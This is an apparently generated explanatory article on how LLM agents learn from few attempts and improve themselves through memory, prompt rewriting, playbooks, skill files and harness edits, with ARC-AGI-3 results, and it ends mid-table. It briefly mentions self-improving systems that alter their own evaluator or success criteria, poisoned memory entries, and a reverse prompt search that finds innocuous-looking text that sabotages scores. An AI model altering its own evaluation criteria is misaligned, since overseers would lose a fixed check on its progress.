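# Sample-efficient learning and self-improvement in LLM agents, and how such agents can be overseen

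## What an LLM agent can change about itself, and what counts as a sample

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next. An LLM agent is a program that runs such a model in a loop. The model writes the next step, ordinary software carries it out, and the result is added to the model's input, until the task is finished or abandoned. Agents of this kind fix bugs, browse the web and operate other software. Without an added mechanism for learning, an agent retains nothing from earlier tasks. Research on self-improving agents tries to use an agent's own attempts to make it better at later ones, and research on sample efficiency tries to do this with few attempts, because each attempt takes time and money. The literature is very young. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) collected 1,250 papers from 2024 to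 2026, and 74% of them appeared in 2026, though its search method favoured recent work.

The idea of self-improving machines is much older than language models. In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a sufficiently capable machine could design still more capable successors, which he called an intelligence explosion. His argument concerned a feedback process in the development of technology and, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, does not require a single program that rewrites its own code. Early systems were closer to such a program. Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, in the early 1980s, stored its problem-solving rules as data that it could edit, but it relied on its user to remove bad rules. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1987 that an evolutionary search could run over learning procedures as well as solutions, and later described the Gödel machine, which changes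 its own code only after proving that the change would be an improvement. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Schmidhuber co-authored, argues that language models removed an obstacle, because earlier systems had to search through raw weights or something like assembly code, whereas a change to an LLM agent can be a sentence of English.

### One attempt at one task

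The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agentic LLM as an LLM plus a harness. The harness is everything around the model that shapes what the agent does: the system prompt (standing instructions at the top of the model's input), the memory, files of reusable skills, the tools, and the code that connects them. Some researchers, including Ren and colleagues, call it the scaffold.

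Suppose a user reports that a program's export function drops the last row of every file, and a maintainer gives the report to an agent. The harness assembles the first input from the system prompt, the bug report, a list of tools and perhaps notes from earlier work. The model outputs an action, a search for the word "export". The harness runs the search, and the list of matching files is the first observation. The model opens one of the files, finds a loop that stops one row early, edits it and runs the project's tests. Two tests fail because another function relied on the old behavior. The model edits that function too, the tests pass, and the agent submits its patch. Feedback then comes from a hidden set of tests, the maintainer's decision to accept or reject the patch, or a second model's review.

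That run from start to finish is a rollout. Its full record, with every observation, action and piece of feedback, is a trajectory. One complete rollout in the real task environment counts as one environment sample. An agent that runs the test suite ten times during a rollout has still used only one sample. If the harness resets the repository and the agent tries the same bug again, it has used two.

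### The update rule

Self-improvement begins when something computes a change to the agent from that record. Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, give the general form. They write an agent system as Π, made up of its models, its context (prompts and memory), its tools, and the architecture that controls the flow of work between them. An update rule f takes the current system, a trajectory τ and feedback r, and returns a new system:

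f(Π, τ, r) = Π′

Applying the rule f after each task in a sequence produces a chain of systems Π₁, Π₂, Π₃ and so on. Gao and colleagues define the aim as finding the f that maximizes the sum of the agent's scores over the whole sequence. This objective favors sample efficiency, because if two agents end up equally good, the one that got there after five tasks has a higher total than the one that needed five hundred.

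*From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) divides the update f into three steps: generate a candidate version of the agent, gather feedback on it, and decide what to retain. The check in the last step is the acceptance test. An agent that rewrites its prompt and keeps the new version only if it helps the agent solve more of a fixed set of bugs has a strict acceptance test, while an agent that appends every lesson to a memory file has hardly any.

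### What changes, and on whose word

Surveys use different terms, but they mostly sort methods by which part of the agent they update and where the feedback comes from. The table classifies six well-known systems in both ways. Most of the classifications come from Zhou and colleagues, and Voyager's comes from Gao and colleagues.

| System | What it updates | Feedback behind the update |
|---|---|---|
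| SEAL | model weights | how well the model performs after training on material it wrote itself |
| GEPA | instructions in the prompt | records of runs, and evaluation of each candidate prompt |
| ReasoningBank | memory | a model's own verdict on whether an attempt succeeded |
| Voyager | library of executable skills | trial and error inside the game Minecraft |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | harness code | scores on coding benchmarks |
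| Hyperagents | harness code, including the part that proposes changes | scores on benchmark tasks |

Choosing between weight and harness updates is mostly a choice about speed and permanence. Ren and colleagues describe weight updates as slow and computationally intensive but stable, with effects on everything the model does. Harness updates are faster and easier to reverse, and people can read them. The researchers also write that harness updates avoid catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old abilities as it learns new ones. This is true of the weights, which don't change, but the researchers acknowledge elsewhere in the survey that learning outside the model doesn't eliminate forgetting and creates other problems, such as poisoned memory entries and prompts that break when a template changes.

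The source of feedback matters at least as much. An agent that reviews its own trajectory can comment on every step, but *From Memory to Skills* (2026) warns that these comments can be generic, blame the wrong step or be made up. Tests and other outside signals are more reliable but much sparser. In the export example, a single failure at the end would leave the agent to work out which of perhaps forty steps went wrong. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem, and it is a large part of why learning from few samples is hard.

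Chen, Wang and Qu rank feedback in a "verification hierarchy", with formal proof checkers at the top and a model's unaided opinion of its own work at the bottom, and observe that demonstrated self-improvement is stronger where the feedback ranks higher. *Agentic Evolution*, a review by Microsoft's Sico Team of roughly 300 papers, similarly finds that the best reported results come where there is a deterministic check independent of the system under test. The two reviews draw on overlapping literature, so they don't independently confirm each other. There is also a selection effect, since 69% of the 45 systems surveyed in *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) improve against a target that a machine can check, such as a test suite or an answer key. Most evidence about self-improving agents therefore comes from coding, mathematics and similar work, and it is an open question how much of it carries over to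 tasks that can't be checked this way.

### How long a change lasts, and when it is recursive

In the export example, the error messages from the first failed test run stay in the model's input and help it make a better next edit. This is in-context learning, improvement that comes from text in the input with no change to the weights, and it is normally lost when the task ends. If the agent also saves a note ("after touching the export code, run the integration tests too"), the next rollout starts with that note. If the agent rewrites its instruction for writing notes so that every future note must cite the failing test behind it, it has changed its own learning procedure.

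*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), a census of 114 studies coded from the full text, uses the same divisions: task-local correction, persistent change, and structural change, which alters the "improver" that proposes updates. It adds criterion change, in which the system alters the evaluator or the definition of success. The part of the system that changes does not determine how long the change lasts. For instance, Test-Time Self-Improvement retrains some of the model's weights for one hard question and then resets them.

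People use "recursive self-improvement" for nearly all of this. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, held a workshop under that name in 2026 whose description covers agents that rewrite their code or just their prompts. Zhou and colleagues apply the term to any system that modifies itself, keeps the change and continues from there, so an agent that only saves notes qualifies. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, use a stricter definition, under which self-evolution becomes recursive when the system revises and reuses the mechanisms that govern its later updates. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) uses the same test, whether a retained change alters how the next improvement is made. Chen, Wang and Qu instead distinguish bounded self-refinement, which works against a fixed outside evaluator, from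 open-ended improvement, in which the system also rewrites the criteria or mechanisms of improvement and no fixed anchor remains. An agent that rewrites its own improver but must still pass the same external tests would be recursive for Pu and colleagues and, on a plain reading, bounded for Chen, Wang and Qu.

The stricter test of Pu and colleagues seems the most useful, because it reserves the word "recursive" for what made Good's argument interesting. Under that test, rewriting the note-taking procedure is recursive, but saving notes is not, however many there are. Coding agents that edit their own code, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, are harder to classify. Their skill at coding is also skill at editing themselves, so a better version may well be better at making improvements, even though the rule for choosing which version to edit next stays as its designers wrote it. Hyperagents goes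 further by putting the component that proposes edits inside the editable program.

An agent that can edit its improver does not necessarily make it better, and few studies check whether it does. Of the 26 studies in the census that claim a better improver, only 4 compare an earlier version with a later one from the same starting point and with the same budget. In most systems the question does not arise because, according to *MetaRSI / RSI2*, the improvement procedure is almost always a fixed program. Some researchers have become careful about using the term "recursive self-improvement". *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), on skills for robots, places its own loop on the first three of the five levels of recursive self-improvement that Duan and colleagues proposed. It does not claim to reach the fifth, at which a system improves the improvement process itself.

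### What "sample efficient" can refer to

In the strict sense, sample efficiency is the performance an agent gains per environment sample. Samples used to choose among candidate changes are easy to leave out of the count. Suppose an agent attempts 50 bugs to gather experience, then drafts 20 new versions of its system prompt and scores each version on 30 more bugs. Gathering the experience took 50 rollouts and choosing among the drafts took 600, so a report that counts only the first 50 omits most of the samples.

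Human labels, tokens and training compute can run short as well as rollouts. A maintainer's verdict on a patch may be more useful than a test result, but maintainers have other work. Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write, and providers usually charge by the token. An agent can use many of them when it reads through long trajectories to extract a lesson. Training compute is the main limit when the weights change.

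Methods often use less of one of these resources by using more of another. Test-Time Self-Improvement estimates which questions the model is uncertain about, has the model write a training example for each one, and runs a small fine-tuning step on it. Ren and colleagues report immediate gains with a fraction of the usual training data. However, the method needs compute for training at the time of use, and because the weights reset afterwards, it has to train again for the next hard question. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes a system for improving how people build language models. Testing a single proposal takes a full training run, so the system learns mostly from predicted gains and uses a small number of real runs to keep the predictor accurate. This reduces compute but adds the risk that the predictor is wrong.

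Because of such trades, a claim of efficiency needs a comparison that holds the total budget fixed. Chen, Zhu and Zheng ask for a baseline that uses the same resources without any recursion, for example by sampling many answers and keeping the best. *Dalek* (2026) cites an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which automatically rewriting the harness, given the same feedback and inference budget, did not consistently beat letting the unchanged agent compute for longer.

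### Other tasks than the ones it learned on

Distribution shift is a difference between the tasks an agent learned on and those it now faces. The agent that learned to run integration tests after changing the export code may next work on a project that has no integration tests, or one in another programming language. The provider may also replace the underlying model, leaving the new one to work from notes written for the old one. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) adds that self-improvement is itself a source of shift. Once an agent has stopped making its early mistakes, the lessons it drew from them may be useless or a hindrance.

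Held-out tasks serve only for measurement. They must stay out of the training data, and Chen, Zhu and Zheng require that no person or part of the loop has used them to choose between candidate changes, saved versions of the model or settings. Picking the best of 20 prompts by their score on 30 bugs, for example, favors prompts that happen to suit those 30. They also ask that the grader not share the systematic errors of the judge that guided the learning. Among the 90 studies in their census that describe their own systems as recursive self-improvement, 90% report some evaluation beyond the development tasks, counting cases where the separation is partial or unstated. Only 60% report results on tasks that played no part in any selection, and this figure was 45% in a smaller random sample that a human reader coded. Held-out tasks can still closely resemble the development tasks. Testing an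 agent on 30 unseen bugs from the same repository can show that it has not merely memorized its answers, but not how well it would do on code from other repositories.

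## Learning a new task from a few attempts

An agent that has no notes on a task, such as working with unfamiliar code, can still improve through in-context learning. It tries the task, fails, and tries again with a record of the failure in its input.

*Reflexion* (2023) is an early, simple version of this procedure. The agent attempts a task and gets a score, which may be just pass or fail. The model then writes a short reflection on what went wrong and what to do differently, the harness adds it to the model's input, and the agent starts over. In the export example, after a hidden test fails, the model might write that the agent changed the loop without checking which other functions relied on it. These agents beat strong baselines by 22 percentage points over 12 rounds on AlfWorld (household chores in a text-only simulated home), by 20% on HotPotQA (questions that draw on several articles)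 and by as much as 11% on HumanEval (short programming problems in Python).

Later systems have changed when the agent reflects and how much of its past it keeps. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes an agent whose evaluator scores the history after every action, and a score of zero makes the agent write a new plan mid-task. It keeps only the three most recent plans. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (Gou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the record of the earlier attempts themselves, typically 60 to 600 turns and over 80,000 tokens for one task. With this record in the input, a coding model's success rate on 749 tasks rose from 5.3% to 76.4%, and a different model's average score on six text-adventure games rose from 18.5 to 45.6. The coding figure probably overstates the method's benefit, because the model faced the same tasks again and the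 record appears to include a successful attempt, so part of the gain may come from repeating a fix already in the record.

### Why a few attempts can be enough

A pass/fail result on a hard task carries very little information. If an agent succeeds with probability p, the average information in one result, measured in bits, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

The result of a fair coin toss carries one bit of information. At a success rate of 5%, close to where the coding model of Gou and colleagues started, learning whether an attempt succeeded gives an average of 0.05 × 4.32 + 0.95 × 0.074, or about 0.29 bits. Most of that comes from the rare successes, since a failure is expected and carries only 0.07 bits.

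An error message can carry far more information than a pass/fail result. If a fault is equally likely to be in any of 1,000 lines of code, a message that names the right line carries log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, as much as 35 pass/fail results at a 5% success rate. Real messages often carry less, because many name the line where the program crashed, which may be far from the mistake that caused the crash. Knowing which line is faulty also may not be enough to repair it. Still, a model that has the message in its input can use it in the next attempt, whereas a learning method that uses only the final score discards it.

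Prior knowledge reduces the number of bits the agent needs. A model that has read many bug fixes will not suspect all of those 1,000 lines equally, because a missing last row suggests a loop that ends too early. If the export code has eight loops, three bits are enough to pick one. But if the fault is not in one of the loops, the same knowledge gives the agent the wrong shortlist, and it may use several attempts working through it.

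### ARC-AGI-3

On most benchmarks it is hard to tell whether a model learned a task on the spot or was trained on something similar. The ARC Prize Foundation designed ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games released in March 2026, to test learning on the spot. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colors and can press a few keys, undo a move or, in some games, click on a cell. The player gets no explanation of what the keys do or how to win, and the games contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols. The first level of each game is easy and introduces the basic idea, and later levels combine it with others. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the benchmark, ten members of the public tried each game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them finished every level without having seen the game before.

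The unit of experience here is the single action, since the learning has to happen during the first play of a game. For each level, the score compares the agent's number of actions, a, with a human baseline, h:

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

The baseline is the upper-median action count among the people who finished the level, which is the third-lowest count when four or five people finished. An agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. An unfinished level scores zero. The printed formula also squares the cap, which would allow 132% on a level, but the paper's text gives the maximum as 115%.

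Later levels count for more. In a game with n levels, level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2 and so on. If the agent finishes the first k levels, its score for the game is

E = min[ (1 + … + k) / (1 + … + n), (1·S₁ + … + n·Sₙ) / (1 + … + n) ]

and the benchmark score is the average of E over all games. Take an agent that finishes three levels out of five, the first at the human baseline and the other two with twice as many actions. It gets (1 + 0.5 + 0.75) / 15, or 15%. Even flawless play on those three levels could not have brought it more than 6/15, or 40%.

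*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that under this rule exploratory moves lower the score quadratically, while reasoning between moves does not lower it. ARC-AGI-3 therefore measures how efficiently an agent uses its environment, but not how much computation it needs. OpenAI estimates from the foundation's game logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games, so a score of 100% does not represent average human performance.

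### From 0.50% to 99.9% in six months

For official scores, ARC Prize uses 55 semi-private games that it doesn't release to developers. At launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50%. GPT-5.5 later scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.78%, according to Zeng, Wang and colleagues in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, cites an official score of 30.16% for Claude Opus 5.

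In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two results for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%, from different harnesses. The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write in its visible replies. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, a step known as compaction. ARC Prize ran Astra with both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it answers.

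| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning in the adapter beats Astra with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness by 34 points. The model could evidently work out the rules of these games from few observations, but with the Standard harness it seems to have kept losing what it had worked out. The odd dip at low effort would fit this explanation, because a model with its private reasoning switched off may do its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps. ARC Prize does not test that idea.

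An earlier OpenAI experiment supports the same conclusion. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens, when the harness retained the model's reasoning and used compaction. The official harness had discarded the private reasoning after every move, so the model had to reinterpret the game each time. It had also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI sells access to both settings and has an interest in attributing a low score to the harness, but ARC Prize's runs of Astra show an effect in the same direction. Neither organization reports the effect of each setting alone.

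The Standard figure is the right one for comparing models. TNW notes that many reports, including its own, compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which mixes the two harnesses. On the Standard harness alone, the score still rises from 7.8% to 62.7%. The adapter figure is more informative about what a deployed agent can learn when it first meets a task, since a company would normally deploy its model with such features on.

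A harness built around particular games can raise a model's score on one game without helping on another. In the foundation's tests before launch, one such harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0.0% on another game. Claims of near-perfect scores on the 25 public games also deserve caution, since the foundation has released a harness that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves. Zeng and colleagues report 98.98% for a harness called Schema, but they reran every game that scored below 80 with a second model and kept the better result, so the figure doesn't measure performance on a single first encounter with each game. Strands Agents later claimed 99.95% with Claude Opus 5, presumably on the public games. Both scores are self-reported.

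With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has learned how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions than people, even on games they could solve. The Standard run cost $26,098 in computing, or roughly $475 per game, compared with about $13 for a human tester's attempt before bonuses.

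It is hard to say how much of the rise since March reflects a better general ability to learn. ARC Prize believes that models had trained heavily on puzzles like those in its earlier benchmarks, whether or not their developers intended it. Its evidence includes a reasoning trace in which Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's numbering of colors, which the prompt had never mentioned. Developers could also generate thousands of practice games like those in ARC-AGI-3. The semi-private games are deliberately different from the public ones, which makes such practice less useful but doesn't rule it out. ARC Prize also cautions that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike most work outside a benchmark, and it does not claim that Astra is a general intelligence.

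### Where learning in context breaks down

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and better harnesses only delay reaching that limit. In the study by Gou and colleagues, the record of one task runs to more than 80,000 tokens, which fits in a current model's input, but the experience from all the tasks in one training run came to as much as 61.7 million tokens. An agent that works for months can't keep its whole past in its input, and compaction means deciding what to leave out before knowing what a later task will require.

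Gou and colleagues found that the useful evidence in long records was scattered among repeated exploration, wordy tool output and details irrelevant to later decisions. They had to rewrite or summarize the records before using them to produce training material. OpenAI adds that a model can perform slightly worse as its context window fills, so old text can be harmful even when it fits.

Wrong diagnoses are harder to deal with, especially without outside feedback such as a test result, a score or a new observation. When a model reviews its own answer without such feedback, the extra computation can expose an arithmetic slip or a contradiction, since checking is often easier than solving, but it cannot supply a missing fact, such as what a hidden test requires. *Reflexion* begins with feedback from the environment, so its gains are weak evidence that models can correct themselves unaided. A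 false explanation also does lasting damage once the agent writes it down, because every later attempt starts from it. In *Continual Harness*, Karten describes an agent for ARC-AGI-3 that grades each of its notes from 1 (an untested guess) to 5 (repeatedly confirmed), to reduce the risk that invented or poorly supported rules dominate its later decisions.

A stronger remedy is for the agent to test its diagnosis by making a prediction and checking it. The player of an ARC-AGI-3 game is never told whether a theory about the rules is correct, but can see the result of every move. The Schema harness has the model write the rules of a game as an executable program, run it against the recorded moves and revise it where its output differs from what happened. In a separate test, Astra was given a place to run code and built similar tools on its own, including a script that compared its predictions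 with what it observed in a maze game. A mismatch between prediction and observation is outside feedback, and it can show which part of the theory is wrong. This feedback is harder to get when an agent can't quickly observe the results of its actions or can't state its theory precisely enough to test it.

A model loses even a correct lesson when the harness clears its context. The coding model that solved 76.4% of its tasks with the record in its input still solves only 5.3% without it. Gou and colleagues propose Experience Distillation to move such gains into the model's weights, while systems like ReasoningBank save short lessons outside the model and retrieve them for later tasks where they are relevant.

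## Keeping lessons in memory, prompts and skill files

When an agent keeps its lessons as text outside the model, the hard part is choosing what to write down and when to show it to the model again.

Suppose a company has an agent that answers questions about its sales database. A manager asks how many orders went out in March. The agent finds a column named `ship_date` in the `orders` table, counts the rows dated March and gives the wrong number, because that column holds the delivery date the customer asked for. The date an order left the warehouse is in `shipments.sent_at`. The agent could have noticed the mistake by reading a few rows, since some orders that nobody has packed yet already have a `ship_date`.

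### Retrieved memory

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan et al., 2025) describes a memory of short items, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of content. After every task, a model reads the trajectory and judges whether the attempt succeeded, without seeing the correct answer. It then writes up to three items, which record strategies to repeat if it judged the attempt a success, or mistakes to avoid if it judged it a failure. The harness adds the new items to the memory without changing the old ones.

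When the next task arrives, the harness computes its embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It finds the earlier task with the closest embedding and copies that task's items into the system prompt, with an instruction to consider at each step whether they apply. After the failed shipping question, the stored item might read:

> A date column's name may not match what it records. Before filtering on a date, read several rows to confirm what the date refers to.

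The item doesn't name the column, because the instructions are to write lessons that carry over to other tasks. The agent will probably retrieve the item when someone asks how many orders went out in April, because that question is worded much like the original. It may not retrieve the item when someone asks which warehouse is slowest, even though that answer depends on the same dates.

The main test used 684 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark built on working copies of websites such as a shop and a forum. The agent attempted each task once, in sequence, and needed no extra attempts to learn. Adding memory raised its success rate from 40.5% to 48.8% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 46.7% to 53.9% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 41.7% to 46.3% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all models from 2025. On SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, the rate with Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 54.0% to 57.4%.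 In one shopping task, the agent without memory looked for a customer's first purchase in the list of recent orders and gave the wrong date, while the agent with memory opened the full order history.

Lessons from failures contributed to the gain. On the shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 46.5% with items from successes alone and 49.7% when items from failures were added. The evidence that lessons carry over between websites is weaker. On the 29 WebArena tasks that span several sites, the same model improved from 10.3% to 13.8%, a difference of one task.

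The judge's verdict matched the true outcome on only 72.7% of the shopping tasks. Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges with accuracies from 70% to 90% and found similar success rates with all of them. This suggests that the method tolerates errors by the judge, but also that much of the benefit may come from sensible general advice, which holds whether or not the attempt succeeded.

The agent did better with memories from one past task than with memories from four. Its success rate on the shopping tasks was 39.0% without memory, 49.7% with items from the single most similar task, and 44.4% with items from four tasks. Ouyang and colleagues attribute the decline to conflicts or noise among the extra items. The harness also never removes an item, so the agent can still retrieve a lesson about a faulty database column after the company has fixed it.

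### Prompt rewriting

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) keeps lessons in the agent's prompt, which the agent sees on every task. It starts with a simple prompt and two sets of practice tasks, one for learning and one for comparing prompts. In each round, GEPA picks a prompt from a pool of candidates and runs the agent on a small batch of learning tasks. A model reads the prompt, the trajectories, the scores and any text from the grader, such as a compiler's error message, and writes a revised prompt. The agent then attempts the same batch again. If the score goes up, GEPA adds the revised prompt to the pool and runs the agent with it on all the comparison tasks.

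In the database example, the revised prompt might contain this passage:

> `orders.ship_date` is the delivery date the customer requested. To find when an order left the warehouse, use `shipments.sent_at`.

Always revising the prompt with the best average score tends to produce only variations on one idea. GEPA therefore keeps every prompt that has the top score on at least one comparison task, unless another prompt scores at least as well on every task and better on at least one. Such a set of undominated options is called a Pareto front. GEPA picks prompts to revise from this set at random, favoring those that lead on more tasks. If prompt A leads on six tasks and prompt B, which contains the passage about `ship_date`, leads on the two shipping questions, GEPA is three times as likely to pick A as B. B stays in the set, so later prompts can still build on it.

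With this selection rule, Qwen3 8B, a small open model, averaged 61.3 on four benchmarks, compared with 54.9 when the optimizer always revised the best prompt. GEPA can still lose a rare lesson at the end, because it returns only the prompt with the best average on the comparison tasks.

### GEPA compared with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights to make higher-scoring behavior more likely. Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores several attempts at the same task against one another. They gave GRPO 24,000 rollouts on each benchmark and used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Training all the weights gave a similar result.

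| Benchmark (Qwen3 8B) | Original prompt | GRPO, 24,000 rollouts | GEPA | GEPA's rollout budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions across several articles) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer (checking claims against articles) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (delegating requests without leaking private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
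| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |

GEPA beat GRPO on five of the six benchmarks and by about 6 points on average, with roughly a sixth of the rollouts. The paper's headline figure of "up to 35x fewer rollouts" comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts. GRPO scored below the original prompt on that benchmark, so the ratio compares GEPA with a training run that produced no improvement. The number of rollouts GEPA needed to match GRPO's best validation scores, between 243 and 1,179, is a fairer measure of its speed.

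Most of GEPA's rollouts went into comparing prompts. GEPA needed between 79 and 737 rollouts on the learning tasks to reach its best result. The rollout budget leaves out the calls in which a model reads trajectories and rewrites the prompt, because Agrawal and colleagues define a rollout as a run of the system plus its evaluation. The comparison therefore covers environment samples but not total compute.

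On AIME-2025, optimizing the prompt helped less than changing the weights with GRPO, which suggests a limit of prompt optimization. A prompt can tell a model which column to use, but it is less obvious what instruction would make a small model better at competition mathematics. However, AIME-2025 has only 30 problems. GRPO might also have gained more on the other benchmarks with more rollouts, since some of the training runs that Agrawal and colleagues cite used hundreds of thousands.

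GEPA also works on models whose weights users can't train. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini, it raised the average over the six benchmarks from 53.0 to 65.2. Prompts that GEPA had developed for Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average to 62.0, so most of what they contained was useful to a different model.

### Playbooks and context collapse

A model that rewrites a whole document each time it learns something can lose what the document already contained. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe an extreme case, which they call context collapse, in *Agentic Context Engineering*. They observed it with Dynamic Cheatsheet, a method in which the model rewrites its entire memory after each task. On AppWorld, a benchmark of errands in simulated apps such as email, the memory had grown to 18,282 tokens by step 60, and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model condensed the memory to 122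 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% that the agent reached with no memory.

They also describe a slower loss of detail, which they call brevity bias. Prompt optimizers tend to drift toward short, generic instructions. In one earlier study of prompts for writing software tests, the optimizer kept producing near-copies of "Create unit tests to ensure methods behave as expected". For the database agent, the result might be a valid but useless instruction to use the correct columns.

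Agentic Context Engineering (ACE) prevents a model from rewriting the whole text. It stores lessons as separate bullets in a playbook, each with an identifier and counts of how often it helped or misled. One model call attempts the task and notes which bullets were useful, another draws lessons from the attempt, and a third turns those lessons into a few new or corrected bullets. Ordinary code then merges the changes into the playbook and removes near-duplicates by comparing embeddings. The lesson from the shipping question could look like this:

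> [db-017, helpful 4, harmful 0] `orders.ship_date` is the requested delivery date. Use `shipments.sent_at` for the date an order went out.

As with GEPA, the agent sees the text on every task. But here, no model has to copy out the bullet about shipping when the agent later learns about refunds. If the company renames the column, an engineer can find that bullet and delete it.

With DeepSeek-V3.1 in all roles, ACE raised the agent's average score on AppWorld from 42.4% to 59.4%, while GEPA raised it to 46.4%. ACE used 357 rollouts and GEPA used 1,434. Much of this difference arises because ACE doesn't compare candidate prompts as GEPA does, so it accepts new lessons without first checking that they raise the score on other tasks.

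That makes ACE depend heavily on good feedback. In AppWorld the agent can see whether its code ran, and ACE reached 57.2% without access to the correct answers. Zhang and colleagues also withheld the correct answers on FiNER, a task of labeling figures in financial reports, and accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.3% as the playbook grew during the test. Under the same conditions, accuracy on a second financial benchmark, Formula, rose from 67.5% to 78.5%, so missing answers don't always lead to harmful lessons.

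A long playbook also makes every call more expensive because it adds input tokens. Providers can reduce this cost by caching text that stays the same between calls. In a test with GPT-5.1, 91.8% of ACE's input tokens came from the cache, which cut the input bill to about a sixth of the uncached price. But caching doesn't stop the text from distracting the model. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to find harmless-looking additions to a prompt that lower the model's score. One version with trivia about honey, the Nile and dolphins cut GPT-5 Mini's score on AIME-2025 from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model began to output the answer template without filling it in. Since this search looked for the worst case, ordinary irrelevant lessons will usually do far less damage.

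The two teams disagree about how long prompts should be. Agrawal and colleagues found that the better prompt optimizers tended to produce shorter prompts, whereas Zhang and colleagues argue that models do better with long, detailed playbooks. Most of the disagreement seems to come from differences between the tasks. An agent in AppWorld has to know the quirks of many programming interfaces, but Zhang and colleagues concede that questions like those in HotpotQA often need only brief instructions. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) lets an agent develop its own way of building the context, and the resulting contexts ranged from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens depending on the task. The paper reports higher training accuracy than ACE with 4.8 times fewer rollouts, though training accuracy is weak evidence of performance on new tasks.

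### Skill files

A skill is a folder that contains a main file of instructions, usually named `SKILL.md`, and often scripts and reference documents. At first, the agent sees only each skill's name and description. It opens the instructions if the skill looks useful, and the other files if the instructions point to them, so a large collection of skills takes up little of the model's input until the agent opens one.

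*Trace2Skill* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds such a folder from many attempts at once. For spreadsheet work, the agent first runs on 200 practice tasks with an initial skill. The same model then examines each trajectory separately and proposes an edit to the skill. When an attempt failed, the model can open the output file, compare it with the correct answer and test a fix, and it discards failures that it can't explain. It then merges the edits in groups, and merges the results in turn, until one edit remains. Its instructions for merging are to favor lessons that recur across trajectories and discard oddities. In one run, merging reduced 323 proposed edits largely to four procedures, such as recalculating formulas after a change and reading the result back.

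If `ship_date` had spoiled a dozen practice runs, `SKILL.md` would probably include a general rule to read a few rows before filtering on a date, and a reference file would contain the details about that column. The agent would see the rule whenever it opened the skill, but would see the details only if it also opened the reference file. If the problem had come up once in 200 runs, the merge would probably have discarded the lesson.

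Ni and colleagues started with either a skill from Anthropic or a draft that a model had written from its general knowledge. They tested the results on 200 other spreadsheet tasks with two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, released in February 2026.

| Skill in use | Larger Qwen3.5 (122B) | Smaller Qwen3.5 (35B) |
|---|---|---|
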